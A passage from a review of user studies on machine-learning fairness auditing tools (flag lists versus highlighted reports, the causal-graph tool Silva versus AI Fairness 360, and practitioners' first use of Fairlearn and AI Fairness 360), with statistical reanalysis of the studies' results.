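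Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, used a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false flags. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and examined 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, and kept the expected share of false flags at 10%. They tolerated some false flags because they considered it more harmful to wrongly certify a model as fair.

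The right balance between false flags and missed biases depends on what happens after a measure is flagged. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes between certifying a violation, where a false accusation is harmful, and screening for early warnings, where a miss may be worse. Law and colleagues asked participants to select measures that warranted further investigation, which is closer to screening. An uncorrected threshold is defensible for that purpose, as long as reviewers know that some flags will be due to chance.

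### What participants selected

The highlighted report had a panel for each group showing all of that group's measures, with the flagged ones coloured pale yellow. The list showed only the 12 flagged measures, sorted into four types of bias and ranked within each type. Clicking a group's name in the list opened a panel with all the measures for that group. The researchers told participants about this panel and had them practise with both displays.

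Law and colleagues recruited the 16 participants through internal emails and a message channel for interns at a large technology company. The participants had one to seven years' experience with machine learning, but only six had ever audited a model for bias.

| Average per participant | List | Highlights | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged measures selected (of 12) | 8.19 | 7.31 | .195 |
| Unflagged measures selected | 0.56 | 2.25 | .014 |
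| Share of selections that the tool had flagged | 94.1% | 77.5% | .002 |
| Time (minutes) | 6.58 | 7.73 | .152 |

Participants passed over about a third of the tool's flags in the list and two-fifths of those in the highlighted report. The clear difference between the formats was that participants selected four times as many unflagged measures with highlights. But the standard deviation for unflagged selections with highlights was 2.89, larger than the average, so a few participants probably account for much of the difference. Statistically significant results from small samples also tend to exaggerate effects, so the true ratio may be smaller than four to one.

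Law and colleagues think that participants gave less consideration to unflagged measures when these took an extra click to see. This is plausible, but their results don't include how often people opened the panels, so it is unclear how many never looked and how many looked but found nothing worth selecting. The displays also differed in layout. The list organised measures by type of bias, while the highlighted report kept each group's measures together, which may have made unusual values easier to notice.

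Highlights may also steer people, but the study could not measure this because nobody reviewed a report without them. Earlier breast-screening experiments, described in *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), give some reason for concern. They tested software that marks suspicious areas directly on a mammogram. Accurate marks help readers find cancers, but when the software is wrong, readers miss more cancers and raise more false alarms. Patterson and Kunar suggest that conspicuous marks may worsen this over-reliance by capturing attention.

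Researchers can measure over-reliance in mammogram studies because they know which images contain a cancer. Law and colleagues did not know which biases were real, so their study shows what people select but not whether they are right. If five of the 12 flags were false, a participant who selected eight flags could have caught all seven real biases and made one mistake, or caught three and made five mistakes. The extra 1.7 unflagged measures that people selected with highlights could also be either biases that the tool missed or random variation that looked worrying.

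Eight participants preferred the list, seven preferred the highlights and one was neutral. Those who liked the highlights found it easier to compare groups when every measure was visible. Others felt overwhelmed, and one complained about having to take in 14 numbers per group, which included statistics about the training data.

### Why the time difference is inconclusive

Participants finished 1.15 minutes (15%) sooner with the list. Law and colleagues had predicted this, but the result did not support their prediction (p = .152). It also does not show that the two displays are equally fast. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a high p-value cannot be evidence of no difference, because the calculation assumes there is none.

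The study was too small to settle the question. One way to see this is to calculate the standardized difference, which divides the average change per person by the standard deviation of those changes. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* gives a shortcut that needs only the t-statistic and the number of people who tried both conditions. Law and colleagues reported a t-statistic of 1.51, ignoring its sign, so:

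d = t / √n = 1.51 / √16 ≈ 0.38

The average saving was thus a little over a third of the typical variation in savings between people.

The power of a study is its chance of producing a significant result if a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calculates that a comparison within the same people needs 52 participants to detect a standardized difference of 0.4 with this power. For the slightly smaller difference here, a standard approximation gives:

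n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3775² ≈ 55

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A small correction for the t-test brings the total to 57. With only 16 people, the power, or the chance of detecting a real difference of 0.38, was about 30%.

Even 57 participants may be too few, because the estimate of 0.38 comes from the same 16 people. Brysbaert warns against relying on effect sizes from small studies because those effect sizes vary greatly by chance. If the true standardized difference were 0.2, a study would need about 200 participants.

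Law and colleagues calculated their t-statistic from logarithms, but applying it to the difference in minutes gives a rough 95% confidence interval, from the list being half a minute slower to almost three minutes faster. To show that the displays are equally fast, researchers would need an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance on the smallest difference that matters and then check whether the data rule out differences that large. These data could not rule out even a two-minute difference, which is a lot for a task that takes seven minutes.

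The ten-minute cap may also have hidden part of a real difference in review time, since it was only about one standard deviation above the average time with the highlighted report. If the short list does save time, that may be partly because people skip the unflagged measures.

### Reasons for selecting a measure

When participants explained why they selected flagged measures, they mostly cited a large gap from the rest of the population and a low p-value. The display showed both numbers, and the tool had used the p-value to choose its flags, so these answers partly repeat the tool's criteria. Their reasons for selecting unflagged measures are better evidence of what they considered important.

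Some participants looked for extreme values. A false positive rate of 100% for Below, for example, means that everyone in a group who deserved a better rating received the lowest one. Even a rate this high may not be statistically significant if the group is small enough.

Other model builders compared the gaps across groups and selected the largest, even when it was small in absolute terms. The tool tested each group separately and had no rule for comparing gaps between groups.

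A third consideration was the severity of the consequences. The participant who called incorrect "Below" ratings especially harmful often selected measures for this reason. The tool applied the same threshold to every measure, whether the mistake could lead to someone losing a job or a bonus. Law and colleagues doubt that this judgment can be easily automated, because consequences are hard to model mathematically.

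Finally, participants used the statistics about the training data. One saw a low accuracy that the tool had not flagged, noticed that the training data contained few people from that group, and selected the measure because the model might have learned too little about them. This suspicion is reasonable, but a group that is rare in the training data is often rare in the test data too, so its measured accuracy may be low by chance, and a real problem is harder to prove. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing medical risk models, marks groups below a minimum size instead of testing them and warns against treating an estimate from too little data as evidence that no disparity exists.

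Law and colleagues don't report how many participants gave each reason, so it is unclear which reasons were most common. More recent evidence suggests that concern about consequences extends beyond model builders. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), crowd workers ranked differences in how AI agents portrayed people from different groups. They gave higher priority to cases where they thought more was at stake. The size of the difference predicted priority only for political ideology. However, the workers sometimes accepted stereotypes as realistic, and they gave the lowest overall priority to cases about gender identity, even though the agents repeatedly portrayed non-binary people as seeking privacy.

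### Information load and comprehensiveness

Law and colleagues propose choosing a display based on the task's information load and comprehensiveness. Information load is the number of measures and groups that someone has to review. Comprehensiveness is the extent to which the task requires finding every potential bias. Their example of a task that needs a comprehensive review is mortgage lending, because US law forbids lenders to base decisions on characteristics such as gender or ethnicity. A small school that uses a model to grade assignments might accept a less thorough check.

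| | Few measures to review | Many measures to review |
|---|---|---|
| Must find every potential bias | Highlights | No established solution |
| Can tolerate some misses | Either display | List |

The reasoning is that highlights keep unflagged measures in view but become overwhelming as a report grows, while a list stays short but discourages people from looking further. The study by Law and colleagues supports only part of this. All participants reviewed similar reports under the same instructions, so the study could not test whether the better display depends on the size of the report or the stakes. The evidence that highlights can be overwhelming comes from participants' comments.

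Law and colleagues acknowledge that expert auditors might look beyond a list because they know the harm a missed bias can do, and recommend repeating the study with experts. They defend their choice of participants by arguing that many practitioners are new to fairness work.

The cell without a solution is a serious gap because high-stakes audits often involve many groups. A court that examined the 58 groups in the COMPAS example with ten measures each would have 580 numbers to review. Law and colleagues suggest combining the two displays. An algorithm would estimate each measure's importance, hide the unimportant measures and keep the important ones visible even if they were not statistically significant. Designers would first have to find out what users consider important in different tasks.

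*Divisi* (2025) presents a later tool for exploring subgroups that also combines a list with an overview. Users can reorder the list by giving more or less weight to criteria such as a high error rate or group size. The overview is a map of the dataset that shows which subgroups overlap and which areas the user has not yet examined. The tool has no p-value cut-off, because its designers thought such thresholds might not suit open-ended exploration. It finds subgroups in one part of the data and calculates the displayed numbers from another, so a subgroup that looked extreme by chance in the first part will usually look less extreme in the second.

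## A causal graph compared with automatic bias checks

The short list and the highlighted report both start from an algorithm's flags. Silva, a research tool from Cornell University, leaves more of the search to the user by drawing a causal graph of a dataset and letting people test their own suspicions about which attributes carry bias. In *Silva*, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2020) found that students identified bias more accurately with the tool than with IBM's AI Fairness 360. In a follow-up study of how people work with such tools, *Understanding User Sensemaking in Machine Learning Fairness Assessment Systems*, three of the same researchers (Gu, Yan and Rzeszotarski, 2021) report that exploring gave better results but that some participants preferred the quicker tools. The evidence for Silva's advantage is stronger in the 2020 paper than in the follow-up, which contains several statistical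 errors.

### How Silva works

Silva's screen has four linked parts. In the dataset panel, the user selects attributes, such as age or education, and marks some of them as sensitive. The causal graph shows how the attributes may influence one another. A table lists the sets of attributes the user has saved, and a dashboard of bar charts shows fairness metrics for each set. Yan and colleagues call these sets "groups", meaning groups of columns in the data, such as sex and age, not groups of people.

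Whenever the user saves an attribute group, Silva trains three kinds of model on it: a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression. It calculates five metrics for each model, or 15 values per group. Three metrics measure gaps between privileged and unprivileged people in selection rates, in true positive rates, and in the average of true and false positive rates. The other two are disparate impact and the Theil index, a measure of inequality. The user can add or drop an attribute, save the new group and see how the bars change.

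In an example from the paper, a data scientist checking models that predict reoffending expects sex to affect the outcome directly. But the graph has an arrow from sex to the number of prior offences and another from prior offences to reoffending, so criminal records may stand in for sex. Besides letting users explore the graph, Silva suggests which attributes to examine next by giving their nodes dashed outlines.

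Silva uses an existing software library to infer the arrows from the data, and such algorithms make mistakes. *D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) describes a later causal-graph tool, which was tried on the records of 3,000 people from the Adult income data. Its algorithm wrongly drew an arrow from marital status to gender, although marriage cannot determine a person's gender, and left seven connections without a direction. D-BIAS lets users correct such errors, whereas Yan and colleagues mention letting users help build Silva's graph only as a possible improvement. Two skilled participants in the Silva study also wanted to see how strong each connection was, a feature that Verheyden and colleagues included in FairAware.

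### Why the Berkeley admissions data are a trap

One of the two datasets in the Silva study comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. The women's rate was 0.78 times the men's, so a tool with the usual 0.8 threshold would flag the admissions as biased against women.

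Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 departments they could compare, only four showed a statistically significant bias against women, and six showed one against men. They explain the puzzle with two imaginary departments that treat men and women identically:

| Admitted | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Machismatics | 200 of 400 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
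| Social warfare | 50 of 150 (33%) | 150 of 450 (33%) |
| Both departments | 250 of 550 (45%) | 250 of 650 (38%) |

Women have a lower overall admission rate because most of them apply to the department that rejects a larger share of its applicants. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up.

To allow for the choice of department, an analyst can give men and women the same mix of applications:

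adjusted rate = sum of (department's admission rate for the group × all applicants to the department) / all applicants

In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) apply this formula to six Berkeley departments with 4,526 applicants. The unadjusted admission rates were about 45% for men and 30% for women, while the adjusted rates were 39% for men and 43% for women. Bickel and colleagues used a different method for the whole university and found that it had admitted 60 more women than expected.

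A causal graph can help with this problem by showing a path from sex to department to admission, with no arrow directly from sex to admission. One Silva user said the graph had revealed that admission did not depend directly on sex.

### Thirty students and two tools

Yan and colleagues recruited 33 students, of whom 30 completed the study. Half were novices in fairness analysis, and half had at least some working knowledge of machine learning and fairness. In a 50-minute session, each participant used Silva on one dataset and AI Fairness 360 on the other. For AI Fairness 360, participants used the web interface, which checks a dataset for bias automatically, rather than the code library. The interface can also reduce bias, but the researchers stopped participants before that step. They varied the order of the tools and datasets, and showed a tutorial video for each tool.

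With the Adult data, participants had to find biases in the income predictions, and the researchers treated race and gender as the correct answers. With the Berkeley data, participants had to decide whether admissions were biased by gender, and the expected answer was no.

Yan and colleagues scored the answers with an F-score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a participant's named biases that are real, and recall is the share of real biases that the participant names. Suppose that three attributes are truly biased and a participant names four, two of them correctly. Precision is 2/4, or 0.50, and recall is 2/3, or 0.67. The F-score is their harmonic mean:

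F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) ≈ 0.57

The harmonic mean is low if either precision or recall is low, so it penalises participants who name attributes indiscriminately. If race and gender were the only correct answers among the Adult data's 14 attributes, a participant who named all 14 would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.14, and an F-score of 0.25.

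The average F-score was 0.63 with Silva and 0.35 with AI Fairness 360. A t-test gave a p-value of about 0.005, but it treated the 60 scores as if they came from 60 different people. The researchers therefore also fitted a mixed-effects model, which accounts for the possibility that scores from the same person are related. The difference between the tools remained significant (F(1,24) = 11.19, p = .0027; this F is a test statistic, not the F-score). Scores varied widely with both tools, with standard deviations of 0.38 and 0.37, so some people did badly even with Silva.

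Skilled participants scored slightly higher on both datasets, but the model detected no effect of skill. Yan and colleagues see this as an encouraging sign that Silva may suit both novices and experts. But with 15 people in each group, the difference would have to be very large, about one standard deviation, for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The skilled participants were also students, so the result is weak evidence about professionals who audit models.

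Participants did better on the Adult data than on the Berkeley data, whichever tool they used. Yan and colleagues suggest that a complex dataset gives people more room to explore. A simpler explanation is that many people would guess race and gender for the Adult data before opening a tool, whereas the Berkeley answer contradicts the overall admission rates.

The study can't show how much of Silva's advantage came from the graph, because Silva also let people choose their own attribute groups, compare three models and see suggestions for what to examine next. To isolate the graph's effect, researchers would have to compare Silva with a version without the graph. Yan and colleagues also developed Silva themselves, and they acknowledge that its features do not match those of AI Fairness 360 one for one.

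Ghai and Mueller controlled for appearance more carefully in their test of D-BIAS. They built an automatic tool that followed the workflow of AI Fairness 360 but looked like D-BIAS, and asked eight graduate students and two software engineers to use both. Participants rated D-BIAS higher for trust, accountability and interpretability, but found it harder to use and more mentally demanding. The researchers set the automatic tool's bias reduction to equal the best that D-BIAS could achieve, so their study compares people's experiences of the tools but doesn't show which one helps them find more biases.

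### Disputes over the right answers

The F-scores depend on what the researchers counted as correct, which is open to disagreement for both datasets. If the Berkeley dataset has no gender bias to find, recall is zero divided by zero. Yan and colleagues do not explain how they calculated an F-score in that case, although half of all the scores come from this dataset.

Whether "no gender bias" is the right answer also depends on which kind of bias is meant. Bickel and colleagues cleared the admissions committees as a whole of bias, but argued that upbringing and education had steered women towards crowded, poorly funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) similarly argues that the outcome can still be unfair because of what drives people's choice of department. A participant who saw a path from sex through department to admission could therefore reasonably call the result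 biased. Yan and colleagues' own description of causal fairness supports this answer, since it requires that a sensitive attribute have no causal relationship to the outcome, even through other attributes.

Even the committees' fairness is uncertain. Bickel and colleagues assumed that male and female applicants to the same field were equally qualified, and acknowledged that this would be very hard to check. If 100 men and 100 women apply to a department, and 50 of the men and 70 of the women are strong candidates, admitting 50 of each makes the admission rates equal but turns away at least 20 strong women. This could happen if some unrecorded factor, such as preparation in mathematics, affects both where people apply and whether they get in. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) allows for such hidden factors and concludes that the available data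 are not enough to determine whether the admissions were fair.

Few people would dispute that income differs by race and gender in the Adult data, but other attributes could also count as biased. Ghai and Mueller traced paths from gender to income through marital status, type of employer and weekly hours. They judged gender's influence on hours undesirable but the influence of hours on income acceptable. Someone who named marital status as biased for similar reasons would get a lower precision score if the answer key contained only race and gender.

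The $50,000 cut-off is another weakness. *Retiring Adult* (2021) calls it idiosyncratic and notes that almost all the Black people and women in the data fall below it. The paper reconstructs the dataset with exact incomes, varies the cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000, and finds that how well methods for reducing bias work depends on the cut-off. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) calls the prediction task "contrived". A participant who finds bias at this cut-off may not be able to find it in a real decision by an employer or lender.

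### What the activity logs show

Gu and colleagues went back to the logs from the 2020 study to see how the students had used Silva. The students mostly used the causal graph, which accounted for an average of 11 of 13 recorded actions on the Berkeley data and about 34 of 40 on the Adult data. They also formed more attribute groups for the Adult data, an average of 5.4, compared with 2.0 for the Berkeley data.

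Their dwell times are less reliable. The average time on the graph was 394.5 seconds for Berkeley and 464.2 seconds for Adult, in sessions that reportedly lasted 1,200 seconds. The standard deviation for Berkeley was 797.9 seconds, but with that average it would be below 600 if every time lay between 0 and 1,200 seconds. So either at least one recorded time exceeded the session length, or one of the figures is wrong. Someone may have left the page open after finishing.

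Several of the significance tests also use the wrong number of people. A standard t-test that compares two separate groups has two fewer degrees of freedom than participants, so the reported 58 degrees of freedom imply 60 people. But only 30 people used Silva, about 15 with each dataset. The table shows the tests recalculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Comparison | Published result | Recalculated with the stated numbers of people |
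|---|---|---|
| Actions on Silva's graph, Adult against Berkeley | t(58) = 3.60, p < .001 | t(28) ≈ 2.55, p ≈ .02 |
| Attribute groups formed, Adult against Berkeley | t(58) = 3.75, p < .001 | t(28) ≈ 2.65, p ≈ .01 |
| Correct answers after a change of view, Silva against AI Fairness 360 | t(58) = 2.28, p = .026 | t(27) ≈ 1.59, p ≈ .12 |

The differences between datasets still hold after the correction, but the difference in correct answers, which matters more for judging the tools, does not. That comparison covers people who changed their minds about which attributes were biased, 15 after using Silva and 14 after using AI Fairness 360. They averaged 0.53 correct answers with Silva and 0.07 with AI Fairness 360, with a standard deviation of 0.78 for both. That standard deviation is impossible for AI Fairness 360 if the scores are simple counts, because an average of 0.07 across 14 people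 means one correct answer in total. The researchers may have subtracted points for mistakes, but they don't mention doing so.

### Twelve students thinking aloud

Gu and colleagues could not tell from the logs why people clicked on something, so they ran a think-aloud study with 12 undergraduates. They excluded people who already knew a lot about bias or the datasets. Each student used two of three tools (Silva, AI Fairness 360 and Google's What-If Tool) on two of three datasets (Adult, Berkeley and the COMPAS data on reoffending). Eight students used each tool. The sessions took place online, and an experimenter prompted anyone who was silent for more than 15 seconds. Two researchers coded the recordings independently, then settled their disagreements.

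Students using Silva typically started a hypothesis from the graph, checked it against the metrics and returned to the graph with a new idea. Later hypotheses often went back to the same few attributes. AI Fairness 360 led people through a fixed sequence of steps. Users of the What-If Tool tried several ideas but rarely connected one with the next.

| Average per participant | Silva | AI Fairness 360 | What-If Tool |
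|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | 5.4 | 2 | 3.9 |
| "False discovery rate" | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The hypothesis counts fit this description of how people worked, but the figures are doubtful. Silva's average of 5.4 and standard deviation of 4.92 are identical to those for attribute groups in the earlier Adult logs, so they may have been carried over from the 2020 study. The standard deviation for AI Fairness 360 is zero, so all eight users formed exactly two hypotheses, a number that the tool's fixed steps may have determined. Gu and colleagues report a significant difference (t(14) = 2.45) without saying which two tools they compared. The published figures for Silva and AI Fairness 360, which are furthest apart, give a t-statistic of only about 1.95 (p ≈ .07).

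A more basic problem is that the paper defines "false discovery rate" as the percentage of attributes that a participant labeled correctly, when the term normally means the share of a person's findings that are wrong. By the paper's definition, a higher rate is better, so What-If users did best (89%) and Silva users did worst (54%). Gu and colleagues present Silva's lower figure as an advantage, so they probably meant the usual definition. Even then, about half of what Silva users identified as bias was wrong according to the answer key. The published test result roughly fits a comparison between Silva and the What-If Tool. For Silva and AI Fairness 360, the same calculation gives a p-value of about .08.

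The What-If results show how long a manual search can take. Users spent an average of 34 seconds analysing each pair of attributes, which included reading the plot and looking at how the data points were distributed. The Adult data have 14 attributes and therefore 91 possible pairs:

14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs, and 91 × 34 seconds ≈ 52 minutes

Participants spent about eight minutes choosing attributes that might be useful, long enough to analyse roughly 14 pairs at that speed. On average, they explored 8.2 of the 14 attributes in the Adult data and 3.9 of the six in COMPAS. However, of the four people who used What-If on Adult, two looked at more than ten attributes and two at no more than four. Gu and colleagues thought some of those who covered the most attributes had not considered what they saw carefully enough. One participant planned to start with the attributes that seemed most likely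 to be biased, but spent the rest of the session on how age related to the other attributes.

The paper reports that Silva users covered 12 of the 14 Adult attributes. This figure may describe the 2020 participants, because it appears alongside the same averages for attribute groups as in the earlier logs. Coverage is also weaker evidence that a user looked at an attribute in Silva, where users can add several attributes to a group at once without looking at each one.

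### Why some people preferred the quicker tools

Six of the eight think-aloud participants who used Silva rated its graph highly, but many of them still preferred the other tool they had tried. The paper is unclear about how many. It reports that three of the eight found exploration confusing and preferred the alternative, but it also seems to attribute this preference to the six who liked the graph. Only three of all 12 participants were satisfied with the automatic recommendations they received. One student liked AI Fairness 360 because it "wasn't trial-and-error".

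Gu and colleagues explain this as satisficing, as Kaur and colleagues explained their own results. Exploring Silva took more effort than the students thought worthwhile. The researchers add that users may be unable to judge how much a tool improves their answers. Someone who can't tell whether an answer is correct has little reason to prefer the tool that takes more work, especially in a study where a missed bias harms nobody. An auditor who had to defend a decision in court might choose differently.

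The preference also differs from the 2020 results, in which participants rated Silva's features more useful than those of AI Fairness 360 (0.90 versus 0.29 on a scale from −2 to 2). The two studies asked different questions, and people can find a graph useful without wanting to use it again. The samples also differed, as half of the 2020 participants had some relevant knowledge, while the think-aloud study excluded people with much experience of bias. Two of its participants misread the causal graph, did poorly and became frustrated. Gu and colleagues observed that more skilled people tended to read the graph correctly and respond faster, so training might make exploration more attractive.

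More interaction did not help by itself. The What-If Tool was highly interactive, but its users had to switch between separate stages to edit data, adjust the model and check fairness. Participants in Kaur and colleagues' 2024 experiment had similar trouble connecting the tool's screens. Gu and colleagues advise linking a tool's parts closely and using its recommendations mainly to help people start exploring or follow up a promising finding. They did not test a tool designed this way.

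## Practitioners using open-source fairness toolkits for the first time

The students who compared Silva with AI Fairness 360 used a web version of the toolkit that checks a dataset automatically. Users of its code library have to name the sensitive features, choose a metric and write the code to compute it themselves. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners attempt this with two toolkits they had never used. Most copied example code, and seven tried to make their model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features such as sex.

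### A tutoring model and two unfamiliar toolkits

The researchers recruited people who had run into fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Participants had an average of five years' experience in programming and three in machine learning. Before the interview, each spent 30 to 60 minutes in a coding notebook with data on about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools. They had to explore the data and train a model to predict students' performance, so that teachers could direct tutoring to those who needed it.

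In the hour-long interview, participants explained their choices and then spent 30 minutes exploring AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, a toolkit that began at Microsoft Research. Both include metrics, along with mitigation algorithms that alter the data, the training or the model's outputs to reduce a measured gap between groups. Participants then picked one toolkit and tried to use it on their own model, thinking aloud throughout. They had only about 20 minutes for this and for questions about their work.

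### Where they stalled

Participants had to decide which features were sensitive before any toolkit could help them. Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was one. Some drew on personal experience, such as a former teacher who worried that teachers might judge pupils by their parents' jobs. Seven of the nine then planned to drop or ignore such features, and none of the seven considered whether other features might stand in for them. Someone who deletes a sensitive column from the dataset can also no longer use it to compare groups.

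Several participants first looked for the quickest way to start using the toolkits. One went straight to Fairlearn's "Quickstart" page, and two others looked for an example notebook to follow. Eight participants noticed that Fairlearn's commands resemble those of scikit-learn, the library they normally used to build models.

The examples influenced how some participants framed the problem. Seven first built a regression model, which predicts a number such as a grade. Five of them switched to classification, which sorts students into categories, because the toolkits supported it better. One replaced a linear regression with a decision tree because Fairlearn's example notebook used one. Switching to classification loses information that is useful for tutoring, because a predicted grade shows how far behind a student is likely to fall, while a yes-or-no label treats a student just below the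 cut-off like one far below it. Only two participants objected to letting the toolkit decide what kind of model to build.

Most people also copied code to measure fairness, and only one tried to reason about what a particular metric or sensitive feature would imply. Copied code uses a metric that someone chose for a different problem. In the tutoring task, the most serious mistake is arguably overlooking a student who needs help. Comparing true positive rates would show whether this happens more often in one group, but comparing selection rates, as a copied example might, would not.

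Participants found the output less daunting when it was shown in charts. At the time, Fairlearn's examples included a dashboard, which six participants called useful. One participant had felt uncomfortable because they could not see what the toolkit was doing to the data, and relaxed when they saw the dashboard. Deng and colleagues did not test whether participants read the charts correctly. Fairlearn's team had stopped developing the dashboard by the time the paper appeared.

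The names of the mitigation algorithms caused trouble too. One participant found Fairlearn's "CorrelationRemover" more intuitive than AI Fairness 360's "DisparateImpactRemover", but the two do different things. CorrelationRemover removes the linear correlation between the sensitive feature and the other features, while DisparateImpactRemover, as Mim describes it, changes the distribution of the data but keeps the ranking within each group.

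Participants expected they would need to explain their results to people who don't write code, and several valued the dashboard for this reason. One participant believed leaders would adopt a toolkit only if it came with a simple notebook and compelling charts. Participants also asked for short tutorials, plain explanations of why to use a given metric, and help from people who knew the education system. In an accompanying survey, 21 of 27 respondents said they would consult legal or regulatory experts about a fairness problem.

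The short session may have encouraged copying, but practitioners describe similar pressure at work. Of the 24 people who answered the survey's final question, 14 agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution. Only 21 of the 71 people who started the survey completed every section.

### How much the drop-out matters

Forty-one practitioners responded to the recruitment message for the interviews. Twenty-three answered the follow-up emails, 14 booked an interview, 12 attended and 11 finished. Of the 12 who answered the emails but did not finish, 11 never attended the session in which they would have used the toolkits, so difficulty with the toolkits is unlikely to explain their absence. The preparatory coding or a lack of time may have deterred some of them.

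The study's proportions are unreliable because 12 of the 23 participants left before finishing. Seven of the 11 who finished tried to fix bias by dropping or ignoring sensitive features. Among all 23, the share could be anywhere from 30% to 83%, depending on how many of the 12 would have done the same. It is also unclear whether the study overstates or understates how common this mistake is. People who stayed may have cared more about fairness than those who left, in which case the mistake is probably more common among practitioners generally. But those who left may have been busier and more experienced, and might have avoided it.

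Some findings don't depend on these proportions. One person who changes a regression problem to suit an example notebook is enough to show that toolkits can have this effect. A toolkit designer can act on that without knowing how often it happens, but a company deciding how much training its staff need would want a larger, more representative sample.

### What experience with a toolkit changed

Deng and colleagues did not compare their participants with people working without a toolkit. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues at Delft University of Technology made that comparison in *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023). They interviewed 30 practitioners, of whom 11 had used Fairlearn, nine had used AI Fairness 360 and ten had no practical experience with fairness methods. All of them explained how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.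 The ten newcomers then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a second task, predicting people's use of medical services.

The team built several possible harms into the data. In the hospital task, for example, region was closely correlated with race, the records allowed only two genders, and the 30-day limit had no justification. Only some of these could show up in a fairness metric. No metric can show whether a hospital should use marital status at all, or how a wrong prediction affects a patient's family.

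Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not think unprompted about whether the model's outputs would be fair. Afterwards they discussed unequal outputs, ways to reduce them, and trade-offs between metrics and accuracy. Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that the toolkits made people more or less likely to consider wider harms, such as intrusive data collection, poor working conditions for data labelers, or the environmental impact of training. They also found no notable difference between users of the two toolkits.

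The before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the toolkit from the effect of learning about fairness. The tutorial explained what algorithmic fairness was as well as how to compute it, and everyone who did the second task had taken the tutorial. One participant gave more credit to the discussion with the interviewer than to the toolkit.

The "checkbox culture" in the paper's title means running a toolkit and then treating the problem as dealt with. Some participants applied every metric without considering what it meant, or called a model satisfactory once its scores reached thresholds they had often picked arbitrarily.

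| Experience with algorithmic fairness | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 |
| Up to one year | 4 of 9 |
| Two years or more | 2 of 11 |

The trend is plausible but uncertain. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference between the first and last groups. People who stay in fairness work for years may also have been more critical to begin with.

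How people had learned about fairness also seemed to matter. All ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or interdisciplinary teams judged metrics by the use case. Half of those who had learned mainly through code looked at all the metrics without reflecting on what they meant. *Surfacing Differences in Practices When Building Fair Machine Learning Systems* (Noritsyna, 2022), a bachelor's thesis from the same project, likewise suggests that training or a job in fairness mattered more than toolkit experience. It also notes that several experienced participants had worked for the toolkits' developers, and that those recruited for their experience could often guess what the study was about. Both could make experienced users look more thoughtful than they would be in ordinary work.

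Deng and colleagues recommend that toolkits warn users about common mistakes and include checklists. Balayn and colleagues are more cautious, because practitioners did not always seem to consider Fairlearn's existing warnings and can treat a checklist as a formality.

### Reasons for choosing a metric or a toolkit

The supplement to the Delft paper lists the reasons participants gave for choosing metrics and who gave each one. Some participants gave more than one reason.

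| Reason for choosing a metric | Participants (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Use every metric available | 11 |
| Weigh the costs of different errors | 9 |
| Ask experts or consult the law | 9 |
| Match the metric to the type of decision | 8 |

Others relied on intuition. One would start with statistical parity and then "go down the list".

People who use every metric still have to choose between them later, because the metrics can disagree about the same model. Of the 11 people who would use every metric, Balayn and colleagues also list four under another reason, so those four had a way to narrow down the results. The other seven are not listed under any of the other three reasons in the table.

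Weighing the harm of each kind of error makes the choice of metric clearer. If a hospital offers extra care to patients the model predicts will return, a missed patient loses that care, while a false alarm takes up staff time. Someone who thinks missing a patient is worse would compare true positive rates across groups. One participant would ask a doctor which metric to use, which is sensible, but the doctor would then have to learn what the metrics mean. Participants also disagreed about who should decide when a remaining gap was acceptable, naming the people affected, the client who had ordered the model, or experts.

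The practitioners chose a toolkit mostly for practical reasons, such as maintenance, documentation and how well it worked with existing code. They often applied the same criterion and reached opposite conclusions. For example, some chose AI Fairness 360 because it fitted their existing code, and others chose Fairlearn for the same reason. Often they knew only one of the two. *From Literature to Practice* (Nguyen, 2024) evaluated 41 fairness testing tools and found that most had serious deficiencies in user-friendliness, documentation and configurability.

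A larger survey raises some doubt about how much convenience drives adoption. *From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 181 software practitioners about their attitudes to fairness toolkits. People who expected the toolkits to help them do their jobs were more likely to intend to use them (standardized coefficient 0.47), as were those with a habit of using them (0.32). Ease of use, colleagues' opinions and organisational support had no statistically significant effect. By contrast, ten of Deng and colleagues' 11 participants said easy integration with their existing work was a precondition for adoption.

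The two results may be compatible. The estimate for ease of use is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.23. The analysis also held expected usefulness constant, so it would miss any effect that ease of use has by making a toolkit seem more useful. The finding on habit is less informative than it looks, because people who already use a tool regularly will report a habit of using it.

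### Judging the finished models

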